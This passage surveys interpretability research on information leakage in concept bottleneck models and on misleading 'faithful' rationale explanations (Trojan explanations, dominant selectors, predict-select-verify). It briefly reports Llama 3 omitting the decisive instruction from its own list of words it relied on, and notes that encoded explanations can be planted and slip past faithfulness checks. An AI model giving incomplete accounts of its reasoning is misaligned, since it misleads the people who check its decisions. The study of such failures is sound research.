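*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. For example, the score for "red wing" might be 0.9 when the beak is hooked and 0.7 when it is straight. Then f can infer the beak shape from the wing score, even if the model's score for the beak is wrong. Parisini and colleagues, citing work on correlated concepts by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), suggest that this redundancy helps a model keep its label accuracy when it predicts the concepts badly. It could also make a user's correction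 less effective, because changing the beak score does not change the information about the beak in the wing score.

### The evidence of 2021

The first studies of leakage appeared within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, narrowed the X-ray bottleneck to a single concept. Such a model should do about as well as a predictor given only that concept's true value. Those predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever concept they used, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts.

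The independent and sequential versions stayed much closer to what the true concept allowed. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only way to make the bottleneck work as intended.

A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when g never sees the label. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained g first and f afterwards. Someone who knew only the true concept values would be right half the time, but the model was right 69 per cent of the time.

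This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", and images that are all "not a 4" lie at different distances from it. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and those positions alone were enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. So g passed on rough information about where each image lay, although its training did not reward this.

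The concepts can even be meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of pixel values with random planes and called each side of a plane a concept. The task was again to tell whether a digit was odd or even, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Number of random concepts | True yes/no values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
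| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

The soft scores did better every time, and the gap widened as concepts were added. The yes/no column also shows that a set of concepts can be useful to f without giving a person an explanation. No one could learn anything about digits from a hundred random planes, yet the formula counts none of that 78.3 per cent as leakage, since the hard values themselves carry the information.

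Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. They labelled the signs of the first two numbers as concepts and left out the third. A network given the true values of these two concepts was right 75 per cent of the time, but jointly trained bottleneck models with the same two concepts exceeded 90 per cent unless λ was large. The two concept scores also contained information about the missing sign, and each predicted it with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The researchers then added an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck to capture the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably, and the named concepts stayed impure.

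Results like these can make a reader believe in a correlation that isn't in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease partly from the concept "increased tremors". The predicted probability of tremors may be a strong sign of the disease because of other information in it, just as the score for "is a 4" predicts whether a 7 is odd. A reader could then easily be misled into concluding that tremors and Parkinson's go together in these patients.

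### Leg colour without the leg

Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which parts of a picture g uses, with saliency maps that highlight the pixels that most affect an output. For "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg colour" all three methods failed to highlight the leg. Independently trained models had the same problem as joint ones, so the label's influence on g during training can't be the whole cause. The researchers were unsure how reliable their maps were, and thought existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

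*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) later reported the same pattern, in which concepts with similar predicted values often have similar maps. A user who sees the right part of the bird highlighted in one map may not realise that the model used the same pixels for several other concepts.

The bird labels may be partly to blame. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A training picture can therefore have a label for leg colour even when grass hides the legs, and a model can then predict that label only from the rest of the bird. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that researchers should try datasets labelled picture by picture before they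 conclude that bottleneck models can't use the right features.

Covering part of an image tests more directly than a saliency map which regions a concept's value depends on. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) say that a model respects locality if its value for a concept depends only on the region that shows the concept. They blacked out bird parts and measured how far each concept's score moved on its scale from 0 to 1. The score moved by 0.113 on average when they covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when they covered an unrelated part. The model could still give the tail's colour with the tail hidden, because it inferred the colour from the body or head. The difference was larger in a set of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. There, the score moved by 0.144 when the relevant region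 was covered and by 0.095 when an unrelated one was.

Correlations between concepts are enough to make this possible, as Raman and colleagues show with a theorem. Suppose the model already predicts some other concepts perfectly, and that s of them are telltale signs of the tail colour. Each sign occurs in at least a share β of the pictures, and when it occurs it gives the wrong colour at most a share α of the time. Then some predictor that never looks at the tail has an error of at most

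α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that no sign is present, if the signs occur independently. With ten signs, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03. The predictor therefore gets the colour of an invisible tail right about 95 per cent of the time and would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

More varied training data helps but doesn't fully protect against the problem. When Raman and colleagues trained models on more of the combinations of concepts in a dataset, a concept's score varied less between pictures in which its true value was the same. They also made artificial images in which the shape on the left gave no information about the shape on the right. They could still push the deepest networks' scores from one end of the scale almost to the other by altering pixels outside the relevant region. They chose those pixels to do the most damage, and many neural networks fail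 under that kind of attack, so the covered birds are better evidence about ordinary use.

The covered birds, like the experiment Sinha and Zhang report, point to misplaced names rather than leakage, and Raman and colleagues insist that the two are separate problems. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove the small differences that leak in the red-wing example, but the score for tail colour would still depend on the bird's head.

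Even a bottleneck with poor locality can weaken some spurious correlations. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint bottleneck model still had an error rate of 48.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for an ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds and was less strongly correlated with any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to have this benefit.

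### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the two kinds of leakage into scores. For the label, they compare how much the predicted concept reveals with how much the true concept does:

leakage about the label = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

The red-wing model gets the maximum of 1 because its score reveals the whole bit, while the true concept reveals none of it. The score for leakage between concepts makes the same kind of comparison for each pair of concepts. Both scores stayed close to zero for models that pass only yes/no values to f, as they should.

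In one comparison, two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes both predicted every concept and label correctly. Replacing their predicted concepts with the true ones, which were the same values rounded, did not reduce the accuracy of the model trained with λ = 0.1. But the accuracy of the model trained with λ = 0.01 fell to 67 percentage points below that of a predictor trained on true concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two models even though their original accuracy was the same.

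Across eight datasets, the score for leakage about the label correlated at between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost in this way. Leakage between concepts usually tracked the loss less closely. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a bad response to correction always indicates leakage, while a good response doesn't rule it out. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that "always" may be too strong. In their X-ray models, corrections helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it had several, although g's predictions were identical in some of these comparisons. Parisini and colleagues try to allow for this by measuring the loss against the best accuracy that the same kind of f can reach with true concepts.

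### The case for benign leakage

By 2025 most researchers in the field regarded leakage as a defect and were designing models to remove it. Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers that. If the model learns to encode information about the spread in its value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also alter that information.

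*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from the same problem but draws the opposite conclusion. Concept labels are expensive, and no one can list in advance every concept a future task will need, so real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A model limited to an incomplete set will make mistakes that an ordinary network avoids, and few people will accept those extra mistakes. The missing information therefore has to reach f somehow, and the useful question is how to let it through without damaging the named concepts.

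The proposal divides the representation of each concept into an aligned part, which a correction overwrites, and a residual part R, which it leaves alone. Leakage counts as benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual holds all the information about the label Y that the input X contains and the true concepts C lack.
- **Localisation:** given everything else in the bottleneck, the aligned part of a concept says about as much about the label as the true concept does given the other true concepts. The information that belongs to "red wing" sits where a user's correction will reach it.

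The second condition is hard to train for directly, but the first has a simple recipe. During training, replace all the predicted concepts with the true ones, let f predict the label from those and the residual, and add the resulting error to the quantity that training minimises. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that this loss does the job in an idealised setting. If f is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is the remaining uncertainty,

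H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow in practice, because reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler for a network than storing a second copy elsewhere. This is an unproven hypothesis about how networks learn.

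The main experiment uses the bird dataset with 22 of its 112 concepts. One model is an independently trained bottleneck, included as the example with very little leakage. The other adds 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concepts and is trained with the new loss.

| | Independent bottleneck | 500 extra units and the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

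The leaky model predicted labels far more accurately than the independent model and predicted concepts about equally well. Correcting its concept predictions also improved its accuracy, and after several corrections it did better than the independent model did with all 22 concepts correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models use the concepts, looking at the five units to which f gives the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the leaky model's top five were also in the independent model's top five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, so 4.31 is about as high as one could expect. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should not count as interpretable if the independent model does.

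Looking at the top five weights tells a reader little about the other 517. The leaky model was about 25 percentage points more accurate at identifying birds than its rival, though its concept predictions were no better. That gain must come largely from the extra units, which an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts leaves out. Many small weights together can decide between two species even if the largest weights are on familiar concepts.

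Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that when the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This reply seems to confuse explaining what makes a bird a sparrow with explaining what f used to predict that it is one. A bottleneck that passes only 22 yes/no values to f may give a poor account of what makes a bird a sparrow, but those values are everything f used. In the leaky model, they are only part of what f used. This may not matter to a user who mainly wants correct labels and a chance to supply hints, but it matters a great deal to someone checking whether the model relies on the background, since 500 unnamed units have ample capacity to encode it. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry, but says they concern neural networks in general and sets them aside.

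### When a correct correction does harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later examined the limits of this proposal in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, while correcting a concept does arbitrarily great harm.

Their proof builds a small example. The label is a number,

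Y = C + 10U,

where C is a concept with a name, U is a factor that nobody labelled, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. (The proof allows any factor above 1 in place of 10.) The model's prediction of C is occasionally wrong. Its residual Z doesn't store U itself. It stores whether U differs from the predicted concept, with 1 for "differs" and 0 for "same". To recover U, f has to combine the two: U is 1 if Z differs from the predicted concept, and 0 otherwise.

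Suppose C = 1 and U = 1, so the right answer is 11, but the model wrongly predicts C = 0. U differs from that prediction, so Z = 1.

| | Concept | Z | U as f works it out | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 10 |

By correcting the concept, the user broke the code that f was using to read U. If the model gets the concept wrong 1 per cent of the time, correcting it every time raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Both conditions still hold, because the concept's slot carries one bit about the label given the residual, exactly as the true concept does, and the residual is only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency.

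The theorem has a narrow scope. Its example has only one concept, so it doesn't cover correcting some concepts in a longer list, and its f fits the uncorrected predictions without the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. The earlier paper had already said that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the response to correction also depends on f. The theorem adds that the conditions don't limit the harm. The experiments challenge the recommended loss more seriously than the theorem does.

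Espinosa Zarlenga's loss rewards a model for doing well once every concept is right. In practice, a doctor or birdwatcher will check a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the average error on the label after every step. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the error, as intended. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

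They therefore add a second loss. Training picks a random set of concepts that are already correct, corrects one more, and penalises any increase in the label error:

penalty = max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it).

The penalty can change f and the residual but not the concept predictions, because the model might otherwise avoid the penalty by predicting concepts less faithfully. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and the worst average harm, measured in the training loss, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. About 78 per cent of species identifications were right with or without either loss.

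These harms are small on average, so 91.2 per cent sounds worse than it is for a typical picture. But averages can hide corrections that seriously damage a few pictures and slightly help the rest. The random orders are also a limitation, because an expert would probably start with the concepts that looked most wrong.

Verghese and colleagues think corrections do harm when they give f combinations of inputs that were rare in its training data. A correction changes the concept but not the residual, so the two may no longer fit together. The same can happen among correlated concepts, even in a complete set, when a user corrects one but not the others that usually occur with it. This would explain why harm grew as the concept sets left more of the label unexplained, since f then depends more on the residual. It also resembles reliance on a spurious correlation, because f has learned how the predicted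 concepts and the residual happen to go together, including any mistakes, and a correction breaks that pattern.

### Obeying a concept and relying on it

High concept accuracy shows that concept scores match their names on images like those in the test set. It can't show that the scores contain nothing else, since the models of 3D shapes had perfect accuracy with and without serious leakage. Comparing label accuracy with the accuracy that the true concepts allow is more informative, because a model that beats this limit must be getting information from somewhere else. But the comparison only works when the limit is low. With all ten X-ray concepts, a predictor given the true values had an error of 0.16, far below the joint model's 0.42, so the comparison would not have revealed the leakage that Margeloiu and colleagues found when they removed nine of the concepts.

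A good response to correction is stronger evidence, since it shows that f uses the concept when a person sets it. Yet the user reads the explanation before correcting anything, and wants to know what f relied on then. Take a made-up model whose score for a species is

score = r + 3h,

where r is 1 if the wing is red and h is 1 if some unnamed unit is active. With both present, the score is 4. Changing "red wing" to absent lowers it to 3, and changing it back restores it, so the model responds sensibly every time and would never incur Verghese and colleagues' penalty if red wings really do favour the species. The explanation "red wing" still leaves out three quarters of the score. If h happens to respond to a background of reeds, no correction of the named concepts will reveal it.

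An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga points to the same conclusion. It used an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no training to predict concepts. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of the network's internal units with the true concept values and penalised errors on the label. The network learned to respond well to corrections, and the 22 units came to track their concepts moderately well, with a ROC-AUC of 80.8 per cent. The paper presents this as evidence that the loss encourages localisation, which it probably is. But all the other units in that layer still fed into the label prediction, so the network could use other information whenever nobody set the 22 concepts.

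## What did Jacovi and Goldberg find wrong with faithful explanations?

Many researchers accept the words a rationale model selects as a faithful explanation because its predictor receives only those words, which seems to leave no room for hidden information of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg examined this standard in two papers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that researchers had never agreed on a definition of faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that highlighted words can meet this standard and still mislead people.

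### Tests of faithfulness

The first paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which rules out some common ways of testing explanations. For example, researchers shouldn't score an explanation against human answers. A person who knows that a review is positive will highlight the praise, but those highlights don't show why a model called the review negative. The same rules apply to models supposed to be interpretable by design.

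Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation shouldn't change much when the input and the output barely change.
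- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the most important words should change the prediction, and deleting the least important ones should not.

The paper lists these assumptions without endorsing them, and the first is especially doubtful. A network that recognises zebras by their stripes and one that recognises them by the savannah will agree on every picture where stripes and savannah are both present or both absent, but a good explanation should still show that the networks rely on different features.

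Researchers have mostly used the assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a counterexample can be found for any method. They want a graded measure instead, under which a method might count as faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. They left defining that measure to future work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one with two conditions. The explanation must predict the effects of specified interventions within a chosen tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered states those interventions produce.

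### Trojan explanations

The second paper is about whether the highlights from rationale models are useful for what people want to do with them. A user may want to dispute a decision, find the source of an error, or decide whether to follow the model's advice. In each case, the user assumes that the predictor based its decision on the meaning of the highlighted words.

Nothing in the training makes this true. Lei and colleagues trained the selector and predictor to minimise

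cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches),

where a switch is a place in the text at which the selection starts or stops. The formula doesn't mention how the predictor should use the words, so any code that the two parts can share is as good as an honest reading.

Jacovi and Goldberg call the result a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three kinds:

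- **The pattern of the highlight.** The selector decides on a label and marks words near the beginning of the text for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor needs only the position.
- **An arbitrary code in the words.** Commas might stand for one class and full stops for another, or the predictor might count capital letters.
- **A default class.** If the selector leaves out every word that suggests any other class, the predictor can choose the remaining class because nothing speaks for the others.

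To find out whether highlights contain such information, they trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decision from the mask alone, which shows the positions the selector marked but none of the words. They tested the 2016 model by Lei and colleagues, a 2019 model by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, a 2020 method that trains the selector and predictor separately. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

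| Dataset | Chance | 2016 model | 2019 model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |

The mask contained some information about the decision in every case here, even with FRESH. This may be partly harmless, since a mask also shows, for example, how long the text is, and length may differ between news topics.

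A second test handles this problem better because it compares the highlights with the full text. The classifier received only counts of highlighted words, capital letters and a few characters, such as commas, dashes and brackets. On IMDB it correctly guessed the 2016 model's decision 57.8 per cent of the time from the highlighted text and 51.2 per cent from the full text. On AG News its accuracy was between 43.3 and 47.7 per cent from the three models' highlights and 41.4 per cent from the full text. So selecting the highlights had made these counts more informative about the decision.

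Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier shows that the information is present, but the predictor may not use it. They conclude only that nothing in these models guarantees that the predictor ignores it.

Other researchers soon showed that models do use such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, which also fits a selector and a predictor together, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. From that pixel alone, the predictor named the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time. A single pixel's brightness doesn't contain enough information for that, so the selector must have identified the digit and encoded it in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues also prove that penalising longer explanations can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the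 penalty grows with every selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, found the same problem in graph networks, which classify structures made of linked nodes. These models also select part of the input and classify from that part. Suppose the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The model is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that solutions like this are optimal for several published designs. They also found that such explanations can arise in ordinary training or be planted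 deliberately, and that many existing faithfulness measures fail to detect them.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought Trojans would be hard to define formally, since what counts as unexpected depends on the user. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that doesn't mention users. An explanation encodes if

P(label | selected values, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | selected values)

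for some explanations that the method actually produces. They imagine an explanation method for pneumonia that shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Height alone says next to nothing about pneumonia, but the fact that the method chose height says a lot. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses much the same test for what it calls label leakage.

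This definition is narrower than the idea of a Trojan. If happy reviewers really use more exclamation marks, a predictor could rely on highlighted exclamation marks without any encoding. Readers who expected the predictor to rely on words would still be misled.

### The dominant selector

A highlight can also look sensible but have little to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg invent this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies it as negative and highlights "disappointed". A user would probably conclude that the model gave that word too much weight.

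In their story, the decision came from "Iran". In the training data, that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the researchers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason to dislike a film. So the selector responds to "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the highlight.

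An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. Twenty of the 100 also mention Iran, and 18 of those are negative. If the selector highlighted "disappointed" in all 100 reviews, the predictor could label them negative with only 60 per cent confidence. If the selector highlights the word only in the 20 reviews that mention Iran, that confidence rises to 90 per cent, and "disappointed" becomes as good a sign of a negative review as "Iran". The selector has strengthened the correlation between the word and the label, but the highlight doesn't show that the increase comes from the mentions of Iran.

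This differs from a Trojan because the predictor may really read "disappointed" as a negative word. The user is misled about why the word was selected. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that tests can miss this problem. Its method starts with a prediction already made and conveys it by selecting words that are themselves associated with that label. These selections passed EVAL-X, a check by Jethani and colleagues that uses a predictor trained on random selections so that it can't learn the selector's code. EVAL-X catches selections that convey the label through a meaningless pixel, but a word like "disappointed" is associated with the label even without a code.

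Puli and colleagues found a related omission when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and list every word it had relied on. In one review, the writer's day was "resplendent", the movie was "hollow", and the ending was "That is it." Llama 3 listed "hollow". When the ending was replaced with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, it listed "resplendent". The ending determined which adjective mattered, but Llama 3 did not list it. The same omission occurred in more than 70 per cent of the data.

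Jacovi and Goldberg's second example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model highlights only "nice" and predicts "positive". Another makes the same prediction but highlights passages that summarise the whole review, good and bad. The word "nice" indicates "positive" so clearly that the first model's selector must already have weighed the rest of the review. A user can't tell from that one word whether the holder's sturdiness affected the decision. The second model's highlight seems to answer this question, but only if its selector really was summarising.

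Jacovi and Goldberg reject the idea of fixing these problems by training models to produce highlights that people find convincing. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and an explanation optimised to persuade serves a different purpose, especially when the decision is wrong. In the Iran example, imitating human highlights caused the problem.

### Lost accuracy

The third failure is that rationale models often make more mistakes than similar models that read the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for the same three methods on nine datasets. On IMDB the number of errors rose by 13 to 22 per cent, so a model that had been wrong 10 per cent of the time would be wrong 11.3 to 12.2 per cent of the time. On the other datasets the increase ranged from zero to 199 per cent. The methods didn't all use the same underlying networks, so these figures can't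 show which method is best.

Jacovi and Goldberg count lower accuracy as a failure of explanation because people can usually point to the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse. This complaint seems weaker than their other two, because a user who knows about the lower accuracy can decide whether the explanation is worth it, while a user looking at "disappointed" can't know about "Iran".

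### What people take a highlight to mean

All of these highlights are faithful by the usual standard, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the standard is incomplete. To fill the gap, they turn to psychology and use a 2019 survey by Tim Miller to distinguish two ways people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to an action. Social attribution supplies an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People attribute intentions even to things without minds. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants described the movements of animated shapes in terms of emotions and intentions. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation system always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

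For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation gets the causal attribution right, and aligned faithfulness requires the social attribution to be right as well. People's expectations depend on the task and the user, so the same highlight can be aligned for one purpose but not another.

The two ways of reading a highlight, as a summary or as evidence, imply different claims:

| Claim about the highlighted text | Summary | Evidence |
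|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | yes |
| The model selected it after deciding | | yes |
| It is enough to make the decision | yes | yes |
| The model selected it regardless of the decision | yes | |
| The model selected it before deciding | yes | |
| It includes everything that informed the decision | yes | |

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that none of these claims necessarily holds for rationale models. A model that selects words first and predicts afterwards may not be a summariser, because the selector may settle on a prediction before choosing the words. In that case the real order is predict, select, predict, and the last step repeats the first. They think a true summariser would have to work without access to the task, and they knew of no model that met this condition.

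Their conclusion may be slightly too strong for the third claim. The predictor reached its decision from the highlighted text, so in that sense the text was enough, though it might not have been if someone else had picked out the same words.

### Parts with misleading names

The argument applies to any model whose parts have names. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied neural module networks, which answer a question by running small networks in sequence. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of pictures, the program finds the dogs, counts them, keeps only the black ones, counts again and compares the two numbers. These steps are easy to follow, and earlier researchers had assumed that the program explained the answer.

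Subramanian and colleagues asked annotators to mark what each module should have found in 536 examples, then scored the modules from 0 to 1 by how well they matched. The most accurate module network gave the right answer 71.2 per cent of the time but scored only 0.11. In one example it answered correctly although "find dogs" had missed a dog that wasn't black, apparently because the "find" module was also doing the filtering.

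There were two main reasons. The counting module had access to the picture's visual features, so it could do the other modules' work itself. The network also represented each word in the context of the whole sentence, so its representation of "car" in "red car" could include "red". The researchers switched to a simpler counting module, removed the sentence context from the word representations, and trained the "find" and "filter" modules on examples with known answers. The score rose to 0.47, and accuracy fell to 68.7 per cent.

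Subramanian and colleagues call the original network unfaithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg say its causal attribution is correct, because the program records exactly which module ran when. In their view, the problem is that the modules' names make people expect something the modules don't do. Concept bottleneck models with leakage have the same problem, because a prediction can come from the named values even though those values contain more information than their names suggest.

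In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) locate the problem more precisely by separating the evidence a method extracts from a model, such as a set of attention weights, from the interpretation someone gives it, such as "these weights show which words mattered". Only an interpretation can be aligned or misaligned, because the numbers have no meaning by themselves. Similarly, a value of 0.9 in a bottleneck is evidence, and "red wing" is an interpretation of it.

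This view is hard to reconcile with one of the rules in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which says that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels. Subramanian and colleagues used human labels to score the modules. If faithfulness includes doing what a name leads people to expect, some such comparison seems unavoidable. But the older rule avoids a real problem, since a module can also score badly because it performs its task poorly. "Find safety pin" scored 0.05, perhaps because safety pins were rare in the data.

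### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to change the order of the steps so that highlights can serve as evidence. They call the new order predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text x and makes a prediction c.
2. The selector chooses a highlight h.
3. The model accepts the highlight only if predictor(h applied to x) = c, so that the predictor makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone.

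The selector can no longer cause the decision, because the predictor has already made it. Accuracy doesn't suffer either, since the prediction comes from the full text. The predictor must handle fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and also trained it on randomly highlighted texts.

Many highlights will usually pass the check, and some are useless. The word "nice" would probably pass for the book holder. Research on human explanation has also found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and Jacovi and Goldberg use this finding to choose a meaningful highlight. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. For a classifier, the question is why it chose class c rather than some other class ĉ, which they call the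 foil.

The user picks a foil and highlights some words, h, that seem to support it. If the predictor doesn't choose the foil from these words, the user has learned that it reads them differently. If it does, the method looks for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction:

h_c = the shortest h + h_Δ such that h_Δ contains at least one word and predictor(h_c applied to x) = c.

The added words, h_Δ, are the answer to the question. A computer can also do the user's part by trying each foil in turn and starting from the longest highlight that leads the predictor to output that foil.

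One of their examples is a news story headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". It belongs under business, but the model classified it as science and technology. With "business" as the foil, the method showed that the model would have classified the story correctly without the headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the prediction to science and technology. This tells a developer much more than a list of technical words would, because it shows which words caused the error.

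### What the highlight guarantees

Predict-select-verify guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision and that the predictor would make the same decision from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the highlight includes everything that drove the decision. Zheng and colleagues raise further objections to the method.

Suppose the predictor reads the full review of the Iranian film and classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran". The selector then highlights "disappointed", and the predictor classifies that word as negative too. The highlight passes the check, but the user is no better informed.

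Contrastive highlights can do better. If the model classifies the review as positive without "Iran", the longest highlight that supports "positive" is every word except "Iran". The method then adds "Iran" to make the prediction negative again. But when several words are each enough to change the prediction, as in the Siemens story, a search that stops at the first answer may omit the word that matters to the user. The search also has to take shortcuts on longer texts, because a 40-word story has about a trillion possible highlights.

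Evidence chosen to support a decision can be one-sided as well. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations chosen to support the predicted class can leave out features that count against it, and so make the class look more likely than it is. For example, if a model gives a review only a 55 per cent chance of being positive, the explanation could still show nothing but praise. The highlighted text may also reveal little about how the model works in general. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) warns that when an explanation only has to be enough to reproduce the prediction, readers may be unable to tell different classifiers apart by their explanations.

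Two common measures of faithfulness correspond to what predict-select-verify promises and what it omits. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score for its prediction when it sees only the highlighted words, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when someone deletes those words from the text, and a large fall is good. Suppose the full review gets a score of 0.9 for "negative". With invented numbers for the two possible highlights:

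| Highlight | Score from the word alone | Score without the word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "disappointed" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Iran" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

"Disappointed" is the more faithful explanation by the first measure and "Iran" by the second. Both would pass the check in predict-select-verify.

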